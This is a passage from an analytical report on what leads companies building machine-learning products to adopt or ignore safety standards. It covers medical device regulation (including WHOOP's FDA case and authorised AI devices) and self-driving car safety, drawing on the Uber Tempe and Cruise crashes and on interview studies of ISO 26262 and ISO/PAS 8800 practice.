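The firm declines the work, although society would gain twice what it costs. Liability alone would change that decision only if the firm expected to pay at least $100 million of the loss.

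Suppose that some hospitals buy only conforming products, and that their orders would add $5 million in sales. The firm gains from adopting the standard if it keeps more than $0.8 million of that as profit, a margin of 16%, which is modest for software. It therefore adopts the standard, even though the accident is no more likely or expensive than before. The three Irish companies with ISO 9000 certificates seem to have reasoned this way. Some of the AI companies that Kilian and colleagues describe seem to reason similarly. They fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules but plan to follow the standards because their customers may be covered.

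The one percentage point is the least certain number in the example. If conformance lowered the chance of an accident by only a tenth of that, it would cost $1 million and save society $0.2 million in expected losses, and the firm would be right to decline. A founder who doubts that the paperwork prevents accidents may be selfish, or may believe the smaller estimate. The example also treats the firm's share of the loss as fixed, but some organisations avoid hazard analysis because they fear a written record would make them more liable.

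### Choosing claims that avoid the rules

A company can sometimes avoid a requirement by describing its product so that the requirement doesn't apply. Medical device law, for example, depends heavily on a product's intended use. An app that "helps you unwind" may count as a wellness product, while the same app sold as a treatment for anxiety may count as a medical device, even if the code is identical.

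WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, sold a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. It told the FDA that the feature was not a medical device, because it was not meant for diagnosis and fell under a legal exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA rejected both arguments in its *Warning Letter* (2025). The agency wrote that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that WHOOP's disclaimers did not change that. WHOOP's website had advertised "medical-grade" insights, and some customers were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. A falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment, and untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke or heart failure.

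WHOOP kept selling the feature. In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on wellness products, and its commissioner said on television that the agency would not regulate devices that simply provide information unless companies called them medical grade. The guidance is more complicated than that, according to JD Supra's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. In June, the FDA ended the case with its *Closeout Letter* (2026). WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements on the modified version. The letter does not describe the changes or state that the feature is no longer a device, and it does not cover later modifications.

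If WHOOP had accepted the FDA's first view, that the feature was a medical device, it would have needed the agency's authorisation to sell it, and ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 would have been the obvious standards to use in its application. The case doesn't show that the feature was unsafe, that the company skipped hazard analysis or that it chose its wording to avoid the cost of one. WHOOP may have believed that it was selling a wellness product.

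Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot in mid-2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). Founders may prefer to blame regulation rather than a shortage of customers, but some who hear the story will still conclude that it is safer for the business to promise less.

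### Rich companies behave in much the same way

Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason for ignoring safety standards, because the practices that fell so far short of ISO 14971 in Rismani and colleagues' interviews were mostly those of large multinationals. Large technology companies could easily pay $1 million, and they could also be made to pay for most of a $200 million accident. In the invented example, a company that expected to bear the whole loss would gain $2 million by spending $1 million.

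Ignorance is not a good explanation either, at least for the companies as a whole. Kilian and colleagues report that large American technology and consulting firms often supply most of the participants in the committees that write AI standards. The employees on those committees may have little contact with product teams, but the companies clearly know that standards exist and consider them worth influencing.

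Delay could partly explain why companies don't adopt the standards, because it costs more when the product is more profitable. Suppose that conformance would avoid $2 million in expected losses but delay a product that would earn $60 million a year in profit. If rivals take the customers in the meantime, a month's delay costs $5 million, more than the losses avoided. A rich company can hire more people to shorten the delay but can't eliminate it. It may also doubt that it would ever have to pay for an accident, particularly if the harm is spread over many users or is hard to trace to its software.

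Large companies may also recreate a startup's incentives within their own teams. A team of ten with a launch date and no budget for safety work has much the same reasons to skip a hazard analysis as an independent firm of ten, though it should find help more easily. The working group behind the 2008 survey assumed that a small department in a large company had significantly different resources from a firm of the same size. If such a department does no hazard analysis, its managers have probably chosen to spend those resources on something else.

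The lack of a requirement, which 24% of small firms cited, may therefore matter more than the lack of resources, which 28% cited. Large companies can also skip the standards because nobody requires them. Some of the agent developers at IBM put regulatory risks first, which suggests that requirements influence even companies with plenty of money. Small companies respond to requirements too. Merantix certified its software, and the startups that began preparing for the AI Act in 2023 were growing companies that worked in several high-risk industries.

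Size still matters. Larger companies in the 2008 survey were about three times as likely to hold a certificate, and a startup with a good reason to conform may run out of money before it finishes. But being small seems to explain why conformance is hard better than it explains why so many companies never attempt it. No study has compared small and large companies that build similar machine learning products outside regulated markets, so how much each of the two causes matters is a judgement.

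Which remedies are likely to work depends on whether a company lacks the money to meet the standards or a reason to meet them. Kilian and colleagues recommend financial support and practical guidance for smaller firms, and free access to the standards would also help. These measures could enable a startup to conform if its customers already want a conforming product. They would do little at a company that could easily afford the work but has no customer, regulator or insurer asking for it.

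## Does a legal requirement make medical AI teams adopt the standards?

Machine learning teams have less choice about safety standards in medicine than in most other fields. A company that wants to sell software to diagnose or treat patients usually has to satisfy a regulator or an approved assessor, and following ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 is the accepted way to show that it worked carefully. This requirement probably leads many teams to adopt standards they would otherwise have ignored. The evidence is indirect, because no study has compared how similar teams work with and without the requirement, and some teams respond to it by staying out of medicine.

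### From a claim to a standard

If a company trains a model to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and sells it to radiologists for that purpose, the stated purpose makes the model a medical device. In Europe, whether a product is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, even if customers use it differently, according to *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (Svempe, 2024), which cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

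The company next works out the device's risk class. In the European Union, the maker of a device in the lowest class can generally declare conformity itself. Software in a higher class needs assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved for this work. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, moved much medical software into a higher class, so many companies that used to assess themselves now need an outside assessor.

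In the United States, the FDA reviews most medical AI devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The standards matter at this stage because a reviewer can't watch the company develop its product. Ekh and Lindbom (2026) point out in *Between Innovation and Regulation*, a master's thesis on medical device development, that the European regulation doesn't specify technical methods. Companies fill that gap with ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and the quality management standard ISO 13485. The X-ray company can show the assessor a risk file that lists a missed collapsed lung, the control that reduces the risk and the test of that control, and the assessor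 will know how to read it.

The standards help less with the parts of the work that are specific to machine learning. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that Europe still has no harmonised standards specifically for AI medical devices. The gaps include data quality, bias and the handling of changes. A team can therefore conform to IEC 62304 and still have no agreed way to show that its training images are good enough. Some companies use FDA guidance to help them follow the European procedures.

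### What 1,614 authorised devices show

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale had 1,614 entries after the update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,553 that went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters are in radiology. The FDA authorised six of the listed devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025.

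The list is good evidence that companies can get machine learning through a review that normally relies on safety standards. It doesn't show how many of them conformed to any particular standard. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, says the devices met the agency's premarket requirements and links to public summaries, which leave out most of what an application may contain. Most of the companies probably followed ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, since getting through review without them is more work, but that is an inference.

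The list also has many more entries than companies. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 576 manufacturers behind the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. A new version of an old device counts again if it received its own authorisation. However, the FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their summaries, so the list misses some.

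The bigger problem is that the list can't show what share of health AI teams use the standards. It omits teams that gave up before applying and teams that sell health software without a medical claim, and nobody knows how many of these there are. Authorisation is also weak evidence of benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three of the cleared devices on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

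### Changed engineering or more paper?

Interviews with medical device companies suggest that the law produces more than compliance on paper, though the evidence that it adds paperwork is stronger than the evidence that it improves engineering.

Ekh and Lindbom held 29 interviews at 15 medical device companies and two consultancies in the sector. Most commonly, a product passed through a series of formal gates, where the company decided whether the project could continue. Between gates, teams worked in short agile cycles, followed the V-model, or combined the two. By contrast, the small Irish software companies in O'Connor and Coleman's interviews, which had no such legal requirement, mostly preferred short cycles with little documentation. But companies in many industries use gates to control spending, so regulation may not be the only reason device makers use them. The interviewees also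 came from device companies in general, not from machine learning teams.

The same interviewees listed the regulatory burden and an extensive quality management system among their main challenges. Ekh and Lindbom recommend keeping that system lean and doing more of the early work before "design control", the stage at which the formal development process begins. This should save time, but it could make the product more or less safe. A team might use the extra freedom to study its users properly, or it might settle the design before anyone has to write down the hazards.

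Evidence from outside software points more clearly to paperwork. Ekh and Lindbom cite research on makers of orthopaedic aids, for whom the additional technical documentation was the greatest burden of the new European regulation. Many were still struggling with it two years after the rules took effect. Their complaint resembles the one about printed forms that Merantix heard from a healthcare developer, although orthopaedic aids have little in common with neural networks.

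*Uncovering Regulatory Affairs Complexity in Medical Products* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2023) helps explain how this happens. It reports interviews with 28 people who work in regulatory affairs, the job of getting products past regulators. Twenty worked for manufacturers and most of the others were consultants. The interviewees found the legal language obscure, including the distinctions between "shall", "must" and "should", and considered European rules harder to read than American ones. People with a scientific background had trouble working out which technical requirement the legal wording referred to.

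If engineers can't work out what a rule means for the product, a specialist can still tell them which document to write, so a team could plausibly comply only on paper without acting in bad faith. The study can't show how often this happens, because the interviewers asked about the complexity of regulation and spoke to regulatory staff rather than to the people who design the devices.

The legal requirement's clearest effect on engineering is on software updates. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, the FDA issued an order keeping the 510(k) requirement for four kinds of radiology AI. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, had asked for a partial exemption for manufacturers that already had a related device cleared. In return, those manufacturers would monitor their products after sale, publish information about them and train users. The FDA replied that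 neither the company nor the public comments had shown that premarket review was unnecessary.

A radiology company can't send every improved model straight to hospitals the way an ordinary cloud software company can. It first has to decide whether the change affects safety, performance or intended use, and whether that change requires a new submission. Some of this work is paperwork, but doing it properly requires change control, which many unregulated machine learning teams lack.

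### Delayed and cancelled products

The best recent figures on how companies respond come from Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*. The survey went to 691 addresses of medical software makers in a European database, and 35 companies replied in April and May 2025. Of these, 31 said that the added costs had a significant or severe impact on them, and 22 said the same of the extra time. Some had gone further:

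| Response to the regulation | Companies | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the launch of a new product | 6 | 26 that had planned one |
| Discontinued an existing product | 8 | 23 that had had more than one |
| Left, or were leaving, the EU market with at least one product | 6 | 35 |
| Were planning or considering closing down | 10 | 35 |

These figures are very uncertain. Only about 5% of the companies contacted replied, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, six cancellations out of 26 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 42%. Companies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and companies that had already closed could not. The questions were also about things done "due to" the regulation, which may have encouraged companies to blame it for the loss of products that might have failed anyway.

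The reported delays are easier to believe. According to Svempe's 2024 review, the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reported that device certification times had doubled to between 13 and 18 months. Some of that time is spent waiting. In the survey, 20 of the 29 companies that needed a notified body had problems with one.

Safety standards account for at most part of this burden. Svempe did not ask about ISO 14971 or IEC 62304, and much of the burden came from clinical evidence, for which 22 companies reported a significant or severe impact. A six-month wait for an assessor is caused by the review system and does not make a company's product safer. A government could shorten that wait without relaxing the standards. The survey also can't show whether the cancelled products would have helped patients, harmed them or made little difference.

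### Approving changes in advance

Retraining fits badly with a system that reviews one fixed version of a product. The FDA's main answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The X-ray company's plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company would need a new submission to have the model detect broken ribs too, because the plan did not cover that. The plan makes the team set its criteria before it sees the results, which is good engineering practice whether or not a regulator requires it.

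According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington, the first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over them and the agency published guidance. Lee and Youn write that nobody has yet measured whether the plans affect which devices get authorised. The plans ought to make medicine more attractive to teams that update their models often, but so far that is only a reasonable guess.

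IEC 62304 is changing more slowly. The second edition, which covers machine learning, was reportedly still a draft in October 2026. Until it appears, manufacturers have to apply the 2015 text to learned components.

### Generative AI and the British commission

No device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, Mesko reports. On August 18, the agency issued a document on how it might regulate such devices. This is a discussion paper rather than draft guidance, so it requires nothing of manufacturers, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate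 generative AI in medtech?*

The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. One runs from software that only gives information to software that acts on its own, and the other measures what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Before sale, a device would go through what the FDA calls a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks, then confirm in clinical conditions that it performs as intended.

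The paper also considers general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company built the model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA information about the model, and device manufacturers could cite that information with permission. This puts the duty on the company that makes the medical claim, as ISO 14971 does. That company would also be responsible for a component that its supplier may update at any time, and the FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would let a manufacturer detect such updates.

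Another question in the paper is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. That resembles the arrangement Harrison.ai offered, which the FDA refused a month later. The agency may see generative devices as a special case, or it may want to hear the arguments before it decides.

Britain is also reconsidering its rules. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on September 10 by the MHRA, the country's medical device regulator, makes recommendations for a future framework. Its three main chapters cover proportionate regulation over a product's whole life, responsibility across the health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. The chairs write that the people they consulted disagreed more about how to use AI in healthcare than about whether to use it, and wanted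 accountability to remain clear. The emphasis on a product's whole life resembles the approach of ISO 14971. The recommendations do not bind manufacturers unless the authorities adopt them.

### Do the rules change teams or select them?

Standards might be widely used in medicine mainly because teams that dislike them build something else, leaving teams willing to follow them. If so, the high use has little to do with the law changing anyone's behaviour.

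We can't tell from the list of authorised devices whether a legal requirement makes teams adopt the standards. Suppose 100 teams have an idea for a health product, and 20 of them would follow the standards anyway. Once the law requires the standards for medical products, the other 80 might all drop their medical claims, leaving 20 products on the list. Or 50 of the 80 might adopt the standards and the other 30 drop their claims, leaving 70. Every listed product comes from a conforming team in both cases, but only in the second did the law lead any team to adopt the standards.

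There is some evidence of selection. Lee and Youn attribute only 13 of the 1,430 authorisations to technology companies, a category of five established software or consumer technology firms that had moved into medical AI. Companies also consider whether a certificate is worth having. In Svempe's survey, only eight of the 35 thought European certification worthwhile if the buyer was an individual consumer, but 21 to 24 thought so for medical professionals, institutions, governments or insurers. All 35 were already registered as device makers, so companies that sell only wellness products would probably be even less keen on certification.

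Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. Merantix's developers knew nothing about certification when they started, and they learned to follow the standards because they had to. The change in European rules also affected companies that had already chosen medicine. In Svempe's survey, about half of the companies that had operated under the old rules had to move a product out of the lowest class. These companies had entered the market under lighter requirements, so a preference for strict requirements can't explain why they took on the extra work. Nobody measured their engineering before and after the change.

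Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily a company can do without the medical claim. A company that sells an X-ray reader to hospitals can hardly drop the claim, so it has to satisfy the regulator or leave the market. The maker of a sleep or mood app can often drop the claim and keep most of its customers.

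## What moved self-driving and car companies towards the standards?

A company that wants to put a self-driving car on an American road may not have to convince anyone beforehand that its software is safe, whereas a company selling an X-ray reader usually has to satisfy the FDA first. Federal vehicle standards cover parts such as brakes and headlights but not driving software, and state rules vary widely. Conforming to ISO 26262 is voluntary.

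Accidents, customers, regulators' questions and competitors have pushed self-driving and car companies towards the standards. Accidents have changed companies fastest, but customers' demands probably do the most to make ISO 26262 part of ordinary work.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and its operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate companies, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she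 was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine where she was going. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

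The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, both in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, it was too late to avoid the pedestrian, and the system was designed not to use emergency braking if it would only reduce the force of a collision.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

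A hazard analysis could easily have included this accident. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies as jaywalkers. Its trainers knew about the hazard, but the software did not account for it, which left the operator as the main safeguard. Uber had evidence that this safeguard was weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the videos. About five months before the crash, it also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

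The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in managing it. ISO 26262, by then seven years old, requires a safety manager and a safety culture in its part on management. Its technical parts deal with malfunctions, so they would not have covered much of what went wrong.

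### What Uber adopted afterwards

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and commissioned an outside review. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The new software accounted for jaywalkers and braked even when it could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

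The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority. The two companies had considered the systems incompatible, but they solved the problem within nine months once it became important enough.

Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development teams, and hired experienced people to run it. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. The unit began building a safety management system, an approach from aviation that covers policy, risk management, checks on whether safeguards work, and training. It expected to finish by 2024.

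Uber published a safety self-assessment in November 2018 and the framework of a safety case in 2019. This was a substantial change, but the changes that the NTSB lists don't include a commitment to conform to ISO 26262. The NTSB didn't ask for one either. It recommended that Uber finish its safety management system. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, so it's unknown how the full plan would have worked at Uber.

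### Cruise, five years later

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, analysed the crash in a set of slides (Koopman, 2024). In his view, the other car's collision with the pedestrian was easy to predict, and the robotaxi should not have moved with a person underneath it.

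California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, recalled their software, lost its chief executive and later hired a chief safety officer. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

After each crash, the company quickly fixed the specific fault and gave safety staff more authority. Neither crash led to a lasting programme that outsiders could compare with a standard, because both parent companies left the business. Although Cruise had the NTSB's detailed account of the Tempe crash to learn from, its car could still misjudge a pedestrian and its safety organisation still needed rebuilding. Two cases can't show how much other companies learned from the crashes.

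### Regulators' questions

By 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles. NHTSA listed 12 areas, such as how a car detects objects, and invited companies to describe their approach to them in a safety self-assessment. Sixteen companies had done so when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote its report, although California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. The assessments varied greatly in detail, and NHTSA did not evaluate them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and check them.

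Pennsylvania got more from a voluntary scheme. After the Tempe crash, which strongly influenced its guidance, the state invited companies to apply for a testing permit that they did not legally need. All six companies testing there applied, apparently because they valued the state's approval. Officials sent every application back for more information or clarification before granting a permit. A state can evidently get answers without a legal requirement by withholding something companies want until they respond. This still isn't evidence that the companies conformed to the standards, since the permit concerned matters such as operator training and fatigue.

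A badly chosen reporting requirement can make safety worse. California requires companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengage, or return control to the operator. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving when it should hand back control.

The federal government came closest to requiring the standards in late 2020, when it proposed a framework based on ISO 26262 and two newer standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. Koopman's May 2024 slides listed the proposal as inactive.

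In 2026, the US government is loosening some rules for self-driving cars and preparing others. In June, it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July it was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The Department of Transportation has urged developers to keep their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

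Texas has a new law on autonomous vehicle safety, described in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas* (2026). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that several states are writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits.

A government rule that cars must give way to ambulances regulates behaviour rather than engineering, so a company can use any development process that produces that behaviour. Such a rule might still encourage hazard analysis, because a company that must keep its cars from blocking ambulances has a reason to find out how that could happen.

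### Customers and rivals

A company that supplies brakes or sensors to carmakers has a more immediate reason to follow ISO 26262, because it may lose the order if it doesn't. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, the 2026 Chalmers thesis, reports that companies throughout the supply chain often expect conformance. This helps explain why most car software developers in Perforce's survey said they had to comply with the standard.

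Carmakers face less pressure than their suppliers because they have no customer asking them to follow the standards. Koopman has written that suppliers often follow safety standards if carmakers pay for it, but that he couldn't find one carmaker that had stated publicly and unambiguously that a whole vehicle conformed to ISO 26262. The nearest case he knew of was the Chinese carmaker GWM, which reported conforming to several parts of the standard but not to those on designing hardware and software. A company like Uber was also outside the usual supply chain, because it was the carmaker's customer rather than its supplier. Uber bought finished cars from Volvo and added its own driving system.

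Companies may also have been influenced by what their competitors published. Aurora published a safety case framework in 2021, after buying Uber's self-driving unit. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, published its own approach in 2023. Once some companies have done this, investors and city officials can ask the others why they haven't. This influence seems plausible, but no study has tested it, and the companies may instead have been responding to the same accidents. A published framework shows how a company intends to argue that its cars are safe, but it usually leaves out the evidence an assessor would need.

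### Koopman's criticism and the companies' replies

Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that the government should make companies follow their own industry's standards, as the 2020 proposal would have done. He argued that companies under pressure to reach the next milestone and funding round have a huge incentive to cut corners and hope they get lucky. Later that year, in slides for San Francisco officials, Koopman (2023) wrote that companies say they follow best practices but "do not conform to their own industry safety standards". Koopman is the primary author of UL 4600, one of the standards he wants the government to require, so he knows the subject unusually well but also has a stake in the outcome.

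Most of the companies' replies available here come through their critics, who may not give the best version of them. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, from the German research organisation, also reports that companies regularly argue against being made to conform, and rejects their reasons in terms close to Koopman's. The main replies are these:

- **The standards don't fit self-driving cars.** This is partly true of ISO 26262, whose rules on code suit learned components badly. But the car still has brakes, motors and computers that the standard covers, and the newer standards deal with automated driving directly.
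- **The company follows the "spirit" of the standard.** Koopman answers that the standards already let a team leave out clauses that don't apply if it justifies the decision, so a company that really follows the spirit could conform. He accepts that lawyers may simply not want to promise anything they don't have to.
- **The company's internal rules are better.** They may be, but outsiders can't check rules that they can't read. If the rules are at least as strict, conforming should also cost little extra.
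- **Requirements would hold back innovation.** The standards don't tell a company which sensors or algorithms to use. They do take time, however.

Companies have also pointed to their test mileage. In his slides, Koopman quotes a claim of five million miles and replies that proving that a system saves lives takes more than 100 million. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. A system ten times as deadly would average one death per 10 million miles, so it would have about a 60% chance of covering five million without killing anyone.

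That reply is somewhat weaker now that Waymo has passed 100 million driverless miles, which it did in 2025. A company with that record can reasonably argue that results matter more than conformance to a standard, but a newcomer with a few test cars can't.

By April 2023, the industry had evidently not made a general commitment to follow its own standards. SAE Update (2023), a magazine from the engineering society that publishes many vehicle standards, suggested, as "just a thought," that companies might publicly pledge to do so.

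### What the newer standards added

ISO 26262 assumes that danger comes from a malfunction. In Tempe, the software largely did what Uber had designed it to do. The Chalmers thesis likewise cites a technical investigation of a 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco that found no hardware or software failure. Three newer documents cover more of this ground. Applied to the Tempe car as an illustration, they differ as follows:

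| Standard | Main subject | Example from the Tempe car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011) | Malfunctioning electronics and software | A sensor that stops working |
| UL 4600 (2020) | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | The claim that the car can predict where pedestrians will go |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Danger without a malfunction | No allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk |
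| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Learned components and their data | Too few training images of people pushing bicycles at night |

Under ISO 21448, a team looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as flood water, that lead a working system to behave dangerously. ABC13 Houston reports that a Waymo car drove into flood water in April 2026, which could happen even if every sensor worked. The team also has to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, and it repeats design, verification and validation as it finds them. The team can no longer justify a learned component's dangerous behavior by saying that the network did what it was trained to do.

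UL 4600 covers the safety case, the argument that the vehicle is safe, including its risk analysis, the design process and the evidence that the automation works. It is meant mainly for finished vehicles that drive themselves, not for test cars with an operator. It also has the company keep checking the safety case through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds. Examples in Koopman (2021) include how often a car comes too close to pedestrians, detection fails, or several sensors fail together.

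A safety case might claim that the car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet records three such entries in the first 10,000 encounters, the team has reason to doubt the claim before anyone gets hurt. Checking claims against fleet data suits learned components because their behaviour is hard to specify in advance and may change after retraining.

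ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component in the most detail. A team following it turns a goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into measurable requirements, manages the data from collection to maintenance, and analyses whether the dataset could introduce a danger. The team then tests the system, builds a safety argument and monitors the system in use. The document has 49 mandatory requirements, but the Chalmers thesis cites earlier research that found the guidance too general for a team to know exactly what to do.

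### What the Chalmers interviews found

The Chalmers thesis is the most direct evidence on whether companies use ISO/PAS 8800. It was carried out with IBM in Gothenburg and draws on interviews with 12 people, who had an average of 21 years' experience. Most of these interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The thesis then makes proposals, which six other people evaluated in interviews of about an hour. The participants included safety engineers, researchers, business developers and a conformance specialist.

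Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies generally had no formal process for conforming to it. One said only that the company was thinking about it and ought to address it. The thesis gives two reasons: no law requires conformance, and the document is still likely to change. A company that builds its process around the current text may have to redo that process when a full standard appears. One participant called the relationship between standards and industry "a chicken and egg thing", because the industry needs the standard to develop good practice and the committee needs good practice to write the standard.

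Because few people had used ISO/PAS 8800, much of the discussion was about ISO 26262. One functional safety engineer said it was fairly common, and reprehensible, for developers to "sit and program" first and for the systems group to do the hazard analysis afterwards. A late analysis can still find a hazard, but fixing it means changing finished work, so the team will be tempted to decide that the hazard is acceptable. Another safety engineer said that some teams left the requirements until the end, then saw ISO 26262 as an obstacle when someone tried to correct this.

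An industry researcher said, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." The thesis doesn't explain what "that" refers to. The same person complained that nobody can list the millions of ways software might fail, or write a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and said that auditors usually understood this and accepted evidence of "some job". The remark may therefore concern particular requirements rather than the whole standard. As one person's opinion, it can't establish that companies routinely make false claims.

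It seems to contradict Koopman, who could find no carmaker that claimed full conformance. Both could be right, because a company may tell auditors and customers that it complies to win business, but avoid saying so in public, where a lawyer could quote it after an accident.

Participants also thought that managers mattered more than tools. One said that trying to introduce quality from the bottom up almost always burned people out, and that companies followed the standard only on paper unless their managers wanted a safety culture.

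The thesis's own proposals are mainly about using AI to reduce the work. They cover five of the document's clauses, and the final version rates how helpful AI tools could be and how much of the work they could take over:

| Work under ISO/PAS 8800 | Help from AI | Acceptable automation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the safety activities | High | Medium |
| Building the safety argument | High | Medium |
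| Writing safety requirements | Medium | Low |
| Managing the data | High | High |
| Verifying and validating the system | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

All six evaluators rejected full automation, mainly because a person or a company has to be accountable. One safety engineer worried that an AI could produce a hazard analysis in which every sentence looked fine but the content was "bogus". AI tools could make it less work to conform to the standards, but they could reduce the work of producing convincing paperwork even more. Nobody has tried the proposals in a real development project, so the ratings are opinions about what might help.

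The sample is too small to estimate how many companies use ISO/PAS 8800. Even if the first 12 participants had come from 12 randomly chosen companies and none had a formal process, about a fifth of all companies could still have had one. In fact, the researchers chose people for their expertise, and eight of the 12 worked in Sweden, where the car industry is known for taking safety seriously. Some safety engineers may have been reluctant to criticise their own work, although the researchers promised anonymity. The researchers also didn't check what people said against any company's documents. The thesis is good evidence that experienced people see these problems, though not of how common the problems are.

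### Does a standard written for AI raise uptake?

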